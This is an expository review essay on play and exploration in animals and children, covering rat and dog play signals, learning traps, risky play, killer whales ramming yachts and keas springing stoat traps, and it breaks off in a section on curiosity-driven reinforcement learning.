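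Bows may partly be self-handicaps, because a bowing dog puts its head below its partner's and briefly makes itself vulnerable. Byosiere and Espinosa cite earlier research on pairs of adult dogs in which the dog that handicapped itself more also bowed more. If bows mainly excused rough behaviour, the more aggressive dog should have bowed more.

Fair play can occur in very competitive species. *Strong Competition Does Not Always Predict Play Asymmetry* (2017) describes South American sea lions, whose males are much larger than the females and compete intensely for mates. Young sea lions nevertheless played in a balanced way, with little risk of escalation. They also limited the number of players in a session and preferred friends and partners of their own age. Their choice of partners may therefore explain the low risk as much as anything they did during play.

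### Rats that cannot call or hear

Rats play mostly in the dark, where a bow would be hard to see. While playing, they make many short calls at around 50 kHz, too high for humans to hear. They also make these calls when they expect something pleasant, so the calls might express a rat's mood, inform its partner, or both.

In *The role of 50 kHz ultrasonic vocalizations as play signals in rats*, Kisko (2014) tested whether these calls signal play. Cutting the nerves that control the larynx silenced the rats. When both juveniles in a pair were silent, playful attacks fell by about half. But their play did not turn into fighting, so young rats do not seem to need the calls to recognise play.

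When Kisko introduced unfamiliar juveniles, by contrast, rats that could call launched more playful attacks on a silent stranger than on one that could call. Living with silent companions may explain the drop in the first experiment, because Kisko, Wöhr and colleagues report in *From Play to Aggression* that even intact rats became less playful when they shared a cage with devocalised ones.

The calls seem to matter more to adults, whose play is rougher. Kisko introduced each of six adult males to two strangers, one silent and one able to call. Aggressive attacks and threat displays were more common in the pairs with a silent rat. *Avoiding escalation from play to aggression in adult male rats* (Burke, Kisko and colleagues, 2017) later found that play became rougher in all the pairs of unfamiliar males, but serious biting occurred only in pairs with a silent member. Lower calls, at 20 to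 30 kHz, seemed most important for calming an encounter.

Kisko's experiment is the best experimental evidence that a play signal prevents fights, but there is another possible explanation. The silent rats had lived in silent pairs from adolescence until the adult tests. They may have played less during those weeks and grown up less skilled at handling strangers, in which case the missing calls would be only an indirect cause of the fights. *What do you hear, what do you say?* (Burke, Euston and Pellis, 2020) provides more direct evidence of communication, because it shows that particular calls by one rat changed what the other was likely to do next.

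Deafening rats affects their play less than one might expect. Kaufmann, Brecht and Ishiyama (2022), in *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex*, cite evidence that deafened rats play less but blinded rats do not. Kisko gives a more specific account of an experiment by Siviy and Panksepp, in which deafened rats pinned each other less but played as often overall. Deafened rats can still call, and calling may itself be rewarding because it triggers dopamine release.

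Kaufmann and colleagues found that rats called when they watched another rat being tickled, but hardly responded to sound and video recordings of tickling. Sound alone may not be enough to spread a playful mood. The researchers suspect that smell contributes, but they tested only four rats.

### Growing up without play

Young animals may also have to learn to interpret their partners. Dingfelder reports that rats deprived of play later overreact to ambiguous behaviour, either attacking or withdrawing. Play-deprived males also misread females' responses and mate clumsily, sometimes mounting from the wrong end.

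In these rats' orbitofrontal cortex, which helps animals interpret social signals, the branches of the nerve cells look unpruned. In their medial prefrontal cortex, which dampens emotional responses, the cells have too few branches. The neuroscientist Sergio Pellis thinks play fighting trains these regions to adjust behaviour to the situation.

Findings from rats without a cerebral cortex fit this idea. These rats still swap roles when they play, but they no longer adapt to their partner, for example by being gentler with a dominant male. The cortex therefore seems to help rats apply the rules of play to a particular partner. The deprivation studies are harder to interpret, because the rats in them may have missed other kinds of contact as well as play.

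### When children's play fights turn real

Children rarely confuse play fighting with real fighting. A reference article from the publisher EBSCO gives an expert estimate that about 1% of children's play fights end in real aggression, usually because the children get overexcited and no adult is there to calm them down.

Adults can use several signs to tell rough play from a real fight. In play, children swap roles, most of those present join in, and they stay together afterwards. In a real fight, children frown, speak angrily and cry, and one child is usually in charge. The others watch, and the two who fought separate afterwards. For *Rough-and-Tumble Play in Human Children*, Scott and Panksepp filmed 20 pairs of children aged three to six in a room without toys, and they concluded that observers can reliably distinguish rough play from aggression.

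The average may hide differences between children. Pellegrini (1994), in *The Rough Play of Adolescent Boys of Differing Sociometric Status*, watched young adolescent boys at recess and grouped them by how much their classmates liked them. Popular, average and rejected boys hardly differed in how much they chased each other, but popular boys differed from the other two groups in the rougher kind of play.

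Time spent in rough play does not measure how often it escalates, though. If rejected boys do get into more real fights, there are at least three possible reasons. They may misread their partners, give unclear signals, or be more aggressive to begin with. A teacher would need to respond differently to each, and could not tell which was the cause by counting fights.

### Calls that reach the adults

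Some play signals may not be meant for the players. Squirrel monkeys are very noisy when they play, even though the noise could attract predators while the young are distracted. Earlier work in primatologist Maxeen Biben's laboratory ruled out the possibility that the calls gave playmates important information.

The researchers then housed four young monkeys apart from a group of adults but within earshot. According to the project's report in the grant database Grantome, adult females watched for predators significantly more when the young were making play calls. They did so even when they could not see the young, so they were responding to sound and not just to the sight of play.

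Young squirrel monkeys may be able to leave some of the watching for predators to adults, unlike the fur seal pups that sea lions caught at play. The experiment involved one small captive group and measured the adults' vigilance, not whether that vigilance saved any young. It does show that a play signal can affect animals outside the game, in this case to the players' benefit.

### What keeps play signals honest?

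If a bow makes another animal lower its guard, an aggressive animal could bow and then attack. Bateson recognised that animals can falsify signals and cited a report of deceit among howler monkeys. If cheating were common, play signals would soon become useless because receivers would do better to ignore them.

Some signals offer a safeguard because faking them would put the signaller at a disadvantage. An animal on its back, or with its head below its partner's, is in a poor position to attack. A bow is a weaker guarantee than lying down, since a bowing dog can spring off in almost any direction. But Byosiere and Espinosa's dogs did not use bows to set up attacks. After a bow, the partner became more likely to make a mock attack, and the bower became more likely to run. A label that takes no effort or risk to attach gives little reason for trust, whether the receiver is a dog or an AI agent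 that has been told its setting is only a test.

Partners can also refuse to play. A single squeak is enough to end a bout between rats, so a player that bites too hard loses its game at once. It may also lose future games if others are as selective as the young sea lions. The dominant coyote pup could do little when her brother ignored 39 of her 40 invitations. Refusal works as a safeguard when the partner is free to leave and likely to meet the same player again. Adult rats began to bite when two strangers shared a closed box, where neither condition held.

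A signal may also be honest because the sender does not fully control it. Bateson distinguished deliberate signals from mood-signs, such as a scent an animal gives off when it is in a certain state. The 50 kHz calls of young rats may be close to mood-signs, since they accompany pleasure and Kisko found no sign that juveniles need them to keep play peaceful. She thinks adult males use them more tactically, to manage tense encounters. If so, adults would also have more opportunity to mislead. These experiments cannot show whether a rat would call playfully before a real attack, because none gave it anything to gain by doing so.

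## What makes children explore, and when do they hold back?

Human children depend on adults for much longer than young squirrel monkeys do, and those adults affect how much children explore and what they avoid. Left to themselves, children are drawn to things they don't yet understand, and the youngest will give up rewards to try them.

### A box with two levers

Children usually prefer a new toy to one they have already seen. In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) asked whether children would stay with the old toy if they had not yet had a chance to work out how it operated. The researchers showed 64 preschoolers, with an average age of just under five, a red box with two levers. One lever made a toy duck pop up from the middle of the box, and the other raised a puppet made of drinking straws.

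With 16 of the children, the experimenter and the child each pressed one lever, always at the same moment, and the duck and the puppet appeared together. This evidence was confounded, so the children could not tell from it which lever did what. The other 48 children, in three groups, also saw each lever pressed by itself. The experimenter then put out the red box and a new yellow box, and let each child play alone for 60 seconds.

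The children who had seen only the confounded evidence played longer with the red box. In two of the other groups the children played longer with the new box, and in the third they split their time about equally. Seeing each lever work once was enough to remove the preference for the red box. During their minute alone, 12 of the 16 children in the confounded group worked each lever separately, as someone would to find out how the box worked. Schulz and Bonawitz did not test whether these children learned how it worked. Most of the children were visiting a science museum, where they may have been more willing than usual to experiment.

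Other experiments suggest that preschoolers are selective about what they explore. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* found that four-year-olds chose new activities and those they could learn the most from. In *What’s in the Box?*, preschoolers considered what they might find and whether the information would be useful later.

### Paying to find out

Children who explored the red box lost only time with the yellow one. Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, designed a game in which players could lose rewards by exploring. Players saw 16 wooden blocks, one at a time, and decided whether to put each on a machine. They gained one sticker for a winning block and lost two for a losing block. If they put a block aside, they neither gained nor lost stickers, and they learned nothing. Adults played for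 stars worth two cents each instead of stickers.

The blocks had either spots or stripes, in black or white, and only one of the four combinations lost. Suppose the losing blocks were white with stripes. A player who sees a black striped block win and a white striped block lose may conclude that all white blocks lose. If the player then avoids every white block, they will never discover that white spotted ones win. Liquin and Gopnik call this a learning trap, because the mistake prevents the player from getting the evidence that would correct it.

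Most adults fell into the trap. In a first study of 42 adults, 10% worked out the rule, while 69% settled on a simpler one that used only colour or only pattern. In a later study, 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults played the game, and the children were more likely to find the rule. For the first four blocks, the players also guessed whether each would win before they saw the result. Children and adults made similar guesses, but they acted on them differently:

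| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to lose | 75.7% | 28.5% | 6.3% |
| Share of winning blocks tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Average final score (maximum 16) | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

Nearly all the children could say beforehand that they would lose two stickers on a losing block. The youngest accepted the loss anyway. They understood the game better than the adults but ended with significantly fewer rewards. The six- and seven-year-olds did about as well as the adults.

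Liquin and Gopnik ran another study to check whether the children had learned more because they had tried more. This time, the researchers chose what evidence the participants saw. Of the four- and five-year-olds who saw all four combinations tested, 59% found the rule, compared with 16% of those who saw only three. The figures for adults were 43% and 6%. Each age group therefore learned much more like the other when it saw the evidence the other would have seen.

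The comparison between age groups is imperfect because the children played face to face with an experimenter, who laid out the tested blocks as a reminder, while the adults played online without this help. The children's advantage also did not clearly extend to blocks of a new colour.

The children may also have had reasons other than wanting information for trying losing blocks. At the end of the last study, the researchers told everyone a rule, demonstrated it and let them play again. The children still avoided only 43% of the losing blocks, while the adults avoided 93%. There was little left to learn by then, so the children may have enjoyed making the machine light up, or cared less about the stickers. Chu and Schulz (2023) found in *Not Playing by the Rules* that four- and five-year-olds went to unnecessary trouble when they were playing, but acted efficiently when they just had a task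 to do. Some animals similarly handicap themselves in play.

### Why explore most when young?

Someone who has just moved to a town benefits from trying several cafés before choosing a regular one. Researchers call trying different cafés exploration and going back to the best one exploitation. Time spent on one can't be spent on the other, and most computer algorithms for this problem explore a lot at first and less as they learn.

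In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Alison Gopnik argues that human life follows a similar pattern. Children know little and have many years to use what they learn, so exploring is worth more to them than to adults. They can take the risk because carers feed and protect them even when exploring goes badly. Mallpress and Špinka's model gave a similar result for play in young animals.

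Some evidence from other species fits this account. Young mice are quicker than adults to reverse a rule they have learned, and young capuchin monkeys are more likely to invent new behaviour. But these comparisons do not show that a long childhood evolved because it allowed more exploration. Children are worse than adults at controlling their impulses, which could make them explore more whether or not exploring benefits them. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* accepts that children explore more than adults but describes the cause as unclear.

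The way children explore also changes with age. *Family context, directed and random exploration profiles, and child socioemotional functioning* distinguishes directed exploration, which means systematically trying the options one is unsure about, from random exploration, which means choosing haphazardly. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* cites work by Meder and colleagues in which random exploration declined between ages four and nine. Liquin and Gopnik cite a study in which children aged 7 to 11 did more directed exploration than adults. In simple tasks, preschoolers can save directed exploration for when the information will be useful later, but in harder tasks this ability seems to take until late adolescence to develop.

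Older children vary their play with toys more, which is consistent with the decline in randomness because varied play can be systematic. *Computational Approaches* found that older children switched more between the different parts of a new toy, and *Early environments and exploration in the preschool years* (Bass and Bonawitz, 2024) found that older preschoolers tried a wider range of actions. A child who presses every button on a toy in turn is trying many actions systematically. Hitting the same button over and over is less varied, but that doesn't make it systematic.

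### The caregiver as a secure base

If carers make it possible for children to explore, children should explore more when a carer is near. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth described the caregiver as a secure base that a young child explores from and returns to when alarmed. In her Strange Situation procedure, a one-year-old plays in an unfamiliar room while the mother and a stranger come and go. Babies typically explored the toys while their mother was present and explored less after she left.

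A child who explores a lot may still be insecure. *Human attachment as a multi-dimensional control system* simulates a child and a caregiver and varies how strongly they avoid closeness. At a moderate setting, the simulated child moved between its caregiver and the objects that interested it. At a low setting, the two stayed close together and the child explored little. At a high setting, the child wandered among the objects and rarely came back. The simulation illustrates why an observer should look at whether a child returns as well as how far it goes, but it is not evidence about real children.

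### A mother's face at the edge of a drop

The hide box in Siviy's experiments gave rats somewhere to retreat, but a caregiver can also tell a child whether to go on. Looking to someone else's emotional reaction for guidance in an uncertain situation is called social referencing. The best-known demonstration used a visual cliff, a table with a strong glass top and a floor that appears to drop away beneath it. In 1985, James Sorce and colleagues placed 12-month-old babies on the shallow side of a cliff with an apparent drop of 30 cm. The mother stood at the far side and held one facial expression. Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues (2008), in *When Infants Take Mothers’ Advice*, report how many babies crossed within two minutes:

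| Mother's expression | Babies who crossed |
|---|---|
| Joy | 74% |
| Interest | 73% |
| Anger | 11% |
| Fear | 0% |

Later studies did not find such a clear pattern. In a 1987 experiment with a slightly smaller drop, 63% of babies refused to cross even when their mothers looked pleased. In a 2004 study, babies whose mothers looked encouraging took an average of 215 seconds to cross, so a typical baby would have counted as refusing under Sorce's two-minute limit. *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* reviewed experiments in which parents showed fear or anxiety towards something new. Babies avoided it more in 11 of the 21 studies that measured avoidance, and showed more fear in 6 of the 17 that measured fear. A parent's frightened face probably makes some babies hold back, but less reliably than the 1985 figures suggest.

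Babies also seem to use these signals mainly when they are unsure. When the researchers repeated the test with hardly any drop, nearly 75% of the babies did not look at their caregiver, according to *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching page from I-LABS, a research institute at the University of Washington. Those who did look and saw fear crossed anyway.

A 30 cm drop may worry one baby and not another, so Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues measured what each child could manage. Twenty-four 18-month-olds walked down a carpeted ramp, adjustable in two-degree steps, and the researchers identified safe, borderline and risky slopes for each child. The mother then either encouraged her child to walk down or discouraged the child from trying, in whatever way she liked. The ramp had no glass over it, so toddlers who misjudged the slope fell, and an experimenter caught them.

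The toddlers refused to walk down clearly risky slopes however much their mothers encouraged them, and walked down clearly safe ones even when told not to. On borderline slopes, they followed their mothers' advice. The sample was small, and another 22 toddlers dropped out or did not complete enough of the test, mostly because they became fussy. But the design is stronger than that of the cliff studies because it measured uncertainty separately for each child.

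This way of using advice protects a toddler from bad encouragement only if the toddler can judge the danger. Experienced walkers can usually judge a slope by looking at it, touching it and rocking at its edge, but new walkers repeatedly plunge down slopes that are far too steep for them. A child of any age couldn't tell just by looking that a pretty bottle contains bleach.

### When a parent's presence makes a bad thing attractive

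A parent's presence alone can change what a child approaches. *Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology* describes experiments in which researchers gave rat pups a mild shock together with a smell. Pups aged about 10 to 15 days later avoided the smell if they had been alone during the shocks, but were attracted to it if their mother had been present. Her presence lowers the pups' level of a stress hormone, which reduces activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in learning fear.

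In 2019, Nim Tottenham and colleagues tried a milder version with 106 children aged three to five, as Jozwiak (2024) explains in *What research tells us (the science bit)*. The children pressed a button when shapes appeared on a screen. A blue triangle came with a loud metallic scraping noise in their headphones, and a purple one came with silence. Some children did this alone, and others had a parent sitting nearby who did not interact with them. The children then learned that there were prizes behind two doors, one marked with each shape, and chose between them.

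Children who had been alone while learning about the shapes consistently chose the door marked with the silent shape. Those who had been with a parent showed a "modest, yet significant" preference for the door marked with the noisy shape. Jozwiak presents this as a sign that secure children are more willing to explore. That is possible, since a child who avoids everything unpleasant may never find out that some of it is harmless. But preferring one door doesn't show curiosity about both, and the children may simply have come to like a shape they associated with their parent.

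How a parent's presence affects the brain is less clear in children than in rats. PsyPost's *Parental presence linked to reduced fear activation in children’s brains* describes an exploratory brain-scan study that linked a parent's presence to weaker fear responses in people aged 6 to 17. They were older than the children in Tottenham's experiment, so the study does not show whether the same process produced the preference for the noisy door.

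A trusted presence can make a harmful thing attractive. Tottenham and her colleagues suggested that this helps explain why children become attached even to parents who abuse them. A young animal that cannot survive without its mother may do better to stay close to her than to learn that she is a source of pain. The noise in the experiment was harmless and the preference was modest, so the study cannot show how strong the effect would be with real abuse. A parent's presence is a sign that help is near, but the thing in front of the child may still be dangerous. Engineers who let a machine explore more freely whenever a supervisor is connected would likewise need to remember that supervision doesn't make what the machine explores safe.

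### Children whose lives are unpredictable

If exploration depends on protection, children with less protection might explore less. *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* tested this in two samples of about 80 children each. The children played a game where they chose between an option that had given good rewards so far and one they knew less about. Those who reported more unpredictable lives were less likely to choose the lesser-known option. The result appeared in both samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

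Holding back could be a reasonable response to such a life. What a child learns is less useful if the world may soon change, and a child who cannot count on the next meal has good reason to take what is available now. *Exploration is associated with socioeconomic disparities in learning and academic achievement* describes a similar theory that adolescents from poorer families explore less because they need to secure immediate resources, and so learn less.

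Other studies have found mixed results. *Effects of Early Adversity and War Trauma on Learning Under Uncertainty* cites one in which children who had lived in institutions exploited known rewards more, and another in which adults who had been maltreated as children explored less. But children who had been physically abused showed more random exploration. Bass and Bonawitz also found that, among 278 preschoolers, those from poorer areas explored toys more variably. They estimated family circumstances from the typical income and education in each child's postal area, a rough guide to any particular home.

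The studies may disagree partly because they count different behaviour as exploration. A harsh or unstable childhood could reduce directed exploration while making a child's choices more erratic, and a study that recorded only how often children tried something unfamiliar couldn't tell these effects apart. The kind of hardship may also matter, since poverty, neglect and violence present a child with different problems. None of these studies randomly assigned children to hardship, so differences in schooling, health or temperament could explain some of the results.

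### Risky play

Even well-protected children seek small amounts of danger. *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* defines risky play as thrilling free play with an uncertain outcome and a possibility of injury. Examples include climbing high, moving fast, using tools, playing near water or fire, exploring without an adult, and rough-and-tumble play such as play fighting.

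People who favour risky play distinguish a risk, which the child can see and assess, from a hazard, which the child can't recognise or manage. A high branch is a risk to a child who can see how far the ground is, while a rotten branch that looks sound is a hazard. Advocates want adults to remove hazards but leave risks to children. In a 2024 position statement quoted in *Risky Play Is Not a Dirty Word*, the Canadian Paediatric Society noted that children now have far fewer chances for risky play. It partly blamed safety measures that try to prevent every injury instead of focusing on serious and fatal ones. The society encourages doctors to see such play as one way to help with obesity, anxiety and behavioural problems.

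The argument against removing all risk is that children need practice to judge it. According to *Environmental pediatric physiotherapy and risky play*, which argues in favour of risky play, children adjust the risk to their own skill and get better at assessing it as they play. Research on slopes supports part of this. Some 14-month-olds can walk down a slope of 28 degrees and others can manage only 4, yet most experienced walkers recognise their own limit. Children judge slopes better the longer they have been walking, whatever their age. This is evidence that experience with a risk improves judgement of that risk, but it does not show that practice with one risk, such as climbing trees, improves judgement of another, such as traffic.

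The wider benefits of risky play are also less certain than campaigners sometimes suggest. *Risky outdoor play in the early years* notes that the strongest evidence for outdoor play is that children who spend more time playing outdoors are more physically active. But outdoor play need not be risky, and active children may ask to go outside more often. Confident children may likewise choose riskier games because they are already good at judging danger. To find out whether risky play itself improves judgement, researchers would have to change how much of it children get and then test them on dangers they had not practised handling.

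Injury figures can overstate or understate the danger of play. Counting grazed knees along with skull fractures makes play look more dangerous than most parents would consider it, while averaging over all children can hide serious harm to a few. Playgrounds where children spend longer will also record more injuries, even if they are no more dangerous per hour. A fair comparison would set serious injuries per hour of play against the hourly rate for whatever the children would do instead, such as organised sport.

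Telling risks from hazards is also harder than the definitions suggest, because the same object can be either. One toddler can assess a slope and walk down it, while another will fall down the same slope without warning, and a playground has to serve both. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues dealt with this by letting the toddlers make their own mistakes while an adult stood close enough to catch them.

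## Does play keep bystanders from harm?

The toddlers on the ramp could hurt only themselves, and an adult stood ready to catch them, but play often affects others too. Animals tend to stop playing when they sense danger, and they hold back so that their partners will keep playing, but these habits don't necessarily make play safe for bystanders.

But these restraints work because a predator may kill a careless player, or a partner may leave and end the game. Harming a bystander may have no such consequence for the player. Care for bystanders would probably evolve only where harming them also harmed the player or its relatives.

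### Rudders off Spain and Portugal

Since 2020, killer whales have been ramming sailing boats off the Iberian Peninsula and breaking their rudders. Ynet's Hebrew-language report *שוב זה קרה* (2026) puts the total at more than 700 encounters by July 2026, ranging from a light touch to hours of ramming. At least eight boats have sunk, most recently the yacht Idem (Live Science, *Killer whales sink another boat off the coast of Spain*, 2026). Penza's *Orcas sink yacht off north-west Spain after targeting three other boats* (2026) reports that whales damaged the rudders of four boats in one small area on 23 July. The Idem sank, another boat was left adrift, and two reached port unaided.

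Specialists at a 2024 workshop on the problem judged play the most likely explanation, and suggested that recovering tuna stocks had given the whales more spare time. The whales have returned to rudders hundreds of times, though they get no food from them. Researchers have identified only about 15 whales that do this, out of a population of fewer than 50, and think the whales learned it from each other. Killer whales elsewhere have had similar fads. In 1987, a female off the west coast of North America began carrying dead salmon on her head. Whales in two other pods copied her within weeks, and by the next summer they had all stopped.

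The main rival explanation is that the whales are defending themselves. Some researchers proposed that a female known as White Gladis began ramming rudders after a traumatic collision with a boat, and that others copied her. Alfredo López Fernández, a biologist who studies the whales, said in 2023 that the behaviour might be defensive. Social media users turned this into a story about revenge, which most researchers reject.

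Eyewitnesses cannot easily tell whether whales that damage a boat are playing. In 2026, whales tore off the rudder of Gage Butler's sailboat, then battered the hull for about eight more minutes (Haro, 2026, *Killer Whales Attack Sailboat In Wild Footage Off Iberian Coast*). Butler thought they were juveniles at play because they looked smaller than the whales he had seen at SeaWorld. Young whales might batter a hull in play, but whales that regarded the boat as a threat might do the same.

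If the whales are playing, making rudders less fun to push might help prevent these incidents, but if they are defending themselves, boats might need to keep their distance.

Whether or not the whales are playing, the burden of their behaviour has fallen mostly on crews, boat owners and rescue services. In October 2025, a family of five had to abandon a sinking yacht off Portugal, although none of them was injured. A crew cannot reliably tell what a whale intends or opt out of the encounter. A dog can walk away when it has had enough of playing, but a crew cannot steer away once the boat has lost its rudder. The whales may be responding only to a large object with a moving part, not to the people aboard.

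Nothing has yet ended the encounters. Spanish authorities have advised skippers to sail close to the coast and, if whales approach, to keep moving towards shallow water, but the Idem sank only 1.3 miles from a headland. The fad may die out by itself, as the salmon carrying did, but it has already lasted six years.

### Porpoises as playthings

The whales that carried salmon on their heads belong to the Southern Residents, a population that eats only fish but also chases porpoises. Giles, Teman and colleagues (2023), in *Harassment and killing of porpoises (“phocoenacide”) by fish-eating Southern Resident killer whales*, collected reports of 78 such incidents between 1962 and 2020. No observer saw a whale eat a porpoise. The porpoise died or probably died in 28 of the incidents, and its fate in the other 50 is unknown.

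The whales pushed the porpoises, held them in their mouths, tossed them and balanced them on their heads. Half of the incidents lasted more than 35 minutes, and the longest lasted five hours. Sometimes the whales let a porpoise escape, then chased and caught it again, so the release didn't give the porpoise a chance to take its turn or leave, as it would a partner in a play fight.

Giles and colleagues argue that this behaviour fits Burghardt's definition of play. Whales sometimes continued with a porpoise long after it had died, which suggests that killing it was not the aim. But they also take two other explanations seriously:

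- **Practice for hunting.** Of the 40 lone porpoises whose age was known, 32 were newborns or calves, which are about the size of an adult Chinook salmon, the whales' main food. Females past breeding age, the most experienced hunters, took part least. But young porpoises are also easier to catch, and many are born in the months when the whales are around.
- **Misdirected care.** Killer whales sometimes hold up a sick or dead calf, and one Southern Resident carried her dead newborn for 17 days in 2018. Most of the females first seen harassing porpoises were of breeding age. This could explain the lifting and cradling, though it fits less well with ramming and tossing.

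The explanations may overlap, since practice can also be play. *Interactions Between Killer Whales (Orcinus orca) and Neonate Long‐Finned Pilot Whales*, which describes encounters off Iceland, warns that behaviour can look playful without play being its main motive. The motive makes little difference to the porpoise. Veterinary pathologists examined seven porpoises that whales had killed. All had died of their injuries, and only one had an illness that might have made it easier to catch.

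A play signal would not have helped these porpoises, even if they could have understood it. A rat can end a play fight by running away, but the whales still chased a porpoise that swam away. Its distress did not reliably stop them either, and an incident ended when the porpoise died or escaped, or when the whales lost interest.

Unlike the salmon carrying, the habit persisted. Of the three pods, L pod accounted for most of the early incidents, and K pod became significantly more involved after 2005. Giles and colleagues allowed for how often researchers saw each pod, but a growing number of whale watchers may still have made the behaviour appear to spread more than it did. Fish-eating killer whales near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula have never been seen harassing porpoises, so the behaviour is not typical of all fish-eating killer whales.

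Bottlenose dolphins kill porpoises too. Cotter (2011), in *New publication*, summarises a study that documented 44 such deaths in California since 2005. In three attacks the researchers witnessed, 92% of the dolphins were known or probable males. The researchers considered play a plausible explanation, as a way to keep up fighting skills or the skills males use to kill young dolphins. High testosterone may also have contributed, since the attacks came at the height of the breeding season.

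### A cat with a mouse

A cat that pats a mouse, lets it run and pounces again may be protecting itself, even though it seems to be holding back as a strong dog does with a puppy. Gajdoš Kmecová, Pet'ková and colleagues discuss this explanation in *Are These Cats Playing?* (2021). A mouse or rat can bite, so the cat may be torn between attacking and keeping its face out of reach. The exaggerated pats and leaps would then be cautious hunting, not play.

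One piece of evidence for this is that hungry cats do more apparent playing with large prey such as rats. A strict version of Burghardt's low-stress criterion would exclude this behaviour, as it would the hungry otters' stone juggling. But even if some of it is play, Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues argue that the cat treats its prey as an object and not as a partner. All the harm falls on the prey, and nothing it does can make the play mutual. According to *TNR and conservation on a university campus*, a cat at play may kill its prey by accident.

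Another cat can end up in the prey's position. Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues would not call a chase mutual play if the cat being chased is unwilling. Two cats may take turns chasing each other until one has had enough and walks off. If the other lets it go, the game ends peacefully. If the other pounces again, the first cat may rejoin the game, leave again or bite. Because a cat can stop being willing within seconds, joining a game does not mean it agrees to the rest of it.

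Cats may also have few clear ways to show which kind of chase they are in. Writers on cats often mention a play face, but Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues found no scientific observations confirming that domestic cats use one as a signal.

The limits on a cat's hunting seem to come mostly from its owner. Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues cite research in which cats brought home less prey when their owners gave them meat or played with them using objects. Prey brought home is an imperfect measure of hunting, because cats may eat or abandon prey elsewhere. Still, the finding suggests that giving a player something else to do can protect a bystander when the player's own restraint does not.

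### Keas and the stoat traps

Keas are large parrots from the mountains of New Zealand's South Island that investigate almost anything new. In the Murchison Mountains they interfered with stoat traps. Conservation workers had set the traps to protect the takahe, an endangered ground-nesting bird, from stoats, which are introduced predators. Goodman, Hayward and Hunt (2018), in *Habitual tool use innovated by free-living New Zealand kea*, found records of sticks poked into 227 different trap-boxes over about two and a half years. In some areas, up to 70% of the traps had been sprung. A sprung trap cannot catch a stoat, so the takahe lost some of their protection. Goodman and colleagues did not measure how many takahe, if any, died as a result.

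The keas mostly interfered with the trap boxes to get the eggs used as bait, not to play. Where workers baited the boxes only with meat, the interference almost stopped. A camera filmed one kea playing with sticks, but away from the box's entrance. In 2014, however, keas poked sticks into boxes that had never held bait. Goodman and colleagues suggest that setting off the trap may have been rewarding in itself, but they say more research is needed to establish this.

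The workers redesigned the boxes repeatedly, and the keas found ways around several of the changes:

| Change to the boxes | What the keas did |
|---|---|
| Pegs to hold them down | Dug around the pegs and tipped the boxes over |
| Finer steel mesh | Apparently pulled out a strand of wire and used it to push the egg into the trap |
| Tightened screws in the lids | Dug away the wood around the screws |
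| Steel plates, side entrances, internal barriers and shielded screws | Almost stopped springing the traps |

A kea could not have learned from the trap that it was putting a takahe at risk, because the stoat might arrive days later and the kea would not see the connection. No signal between the two birds could have helped. The kea were in danger too, and some died after opening the lids.

Keas also damage buildings and other property, and they can be harmed in the process. Old buildings often have lead fittings, which are soft and sweet. New Zealand's Department of Conservation explains that young keas chew everything and copy each other, so if one chews on a nail, the rest of its group want a turn. They keep eating lead even when it makes them ill. Their caution does not protect them, because lead has no warning sign like the smell of a cat.

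People have also retaliated. According to the Kea Conservation Trust's *Threats to Kea*, a government bounty introduced in the late 1860s led to the deaths of an estimated 150,000 keas by the early 1970s. The bounty was a response to attacks on sheep, which the national museum, Te Papa, attributes to the birds' taste for meat and not to play. Keas are now protected, but some people kill them illegally, and the authorities may still move or kill a bird that causes trouble. The trust considers neither of the authorities' methods sustainable or ethical.

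Current advice is to change what the keas find. The Department of Conservation tells householders to remove food and lead and make their property as boring as possible. The Kea Conservation Trust recommends leaving new traps unarmed for at least one or two weeks, until the novelty wears off. Keas that have found a reward may keep coming back after it has gone, the Trust warns, so it is easier to prevent the habit than to break it.

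### Safe for whom?

These cases separate three questions that the phrase "safe exploration" runs together. They apply to any agent that explores, whether it is an animal or a machine:

1. Is the exploration safe for the explorer?
2. Is it safe for partners who have agreed to take part and can still withdraw?
3. Is it safe for bystanders?

Biologists have a fairly detailed account of how threats interrupt play. But stopping play protects an animal only from dangers it can detect, so it did not protect the keas that ate lead or the fur seal pups that did not notice sea lions.

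Play fights seldom turn serious when the partners know each other and either can leave. The evidence for this is reasonably good, though it comes mostly from a few mammals such as rats and dogs.

Whether play keeps bystanders from harm remains largely an open question. The killer whales and porpoises show that behaviour can plausibly meet every criterion for play and still kill a bystander. They do not show how often play harms bystanders, because people report a sunken yacht but rarely a whale that played near a boat without touching it. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to record play near bystanders whether or not anyone was harmed.

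There is also little evidence that players learn to avoid harming bystanders unless they face some consequence themselves. The best-documented success, the redesigned trap-box, worked by putting the trap out of the keas' reach. With a machine, an engineer can instead reduce its reward when it harms others, but must decide in advance what counts as harm and to whom.

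## How does artificial curiosity work, and how does it lead to harm?

An agent that learns only from a task reward may never earn that reward, which leaves it with no successes to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms and rewarded it only for reaching the room farthest from its start. It never got there in any trial. When the researchers added an intrinsic reward for surprise, the agent learned in most trials to reach the goal every time.

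Engineers typically combine the two rewards by adding them:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

They choose β, which sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. Nothing in this sum represents other people unless the engineers put it there.

### Rewarding surprise

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first curious agents, which earned reward for surprise, measured as prediction error. Measuring that error pixel by pixel works badly for an agent with a camera. Leaves moving in a breeze are almost impossible to predict exactly, so the agent could earn reward forever by watching them.

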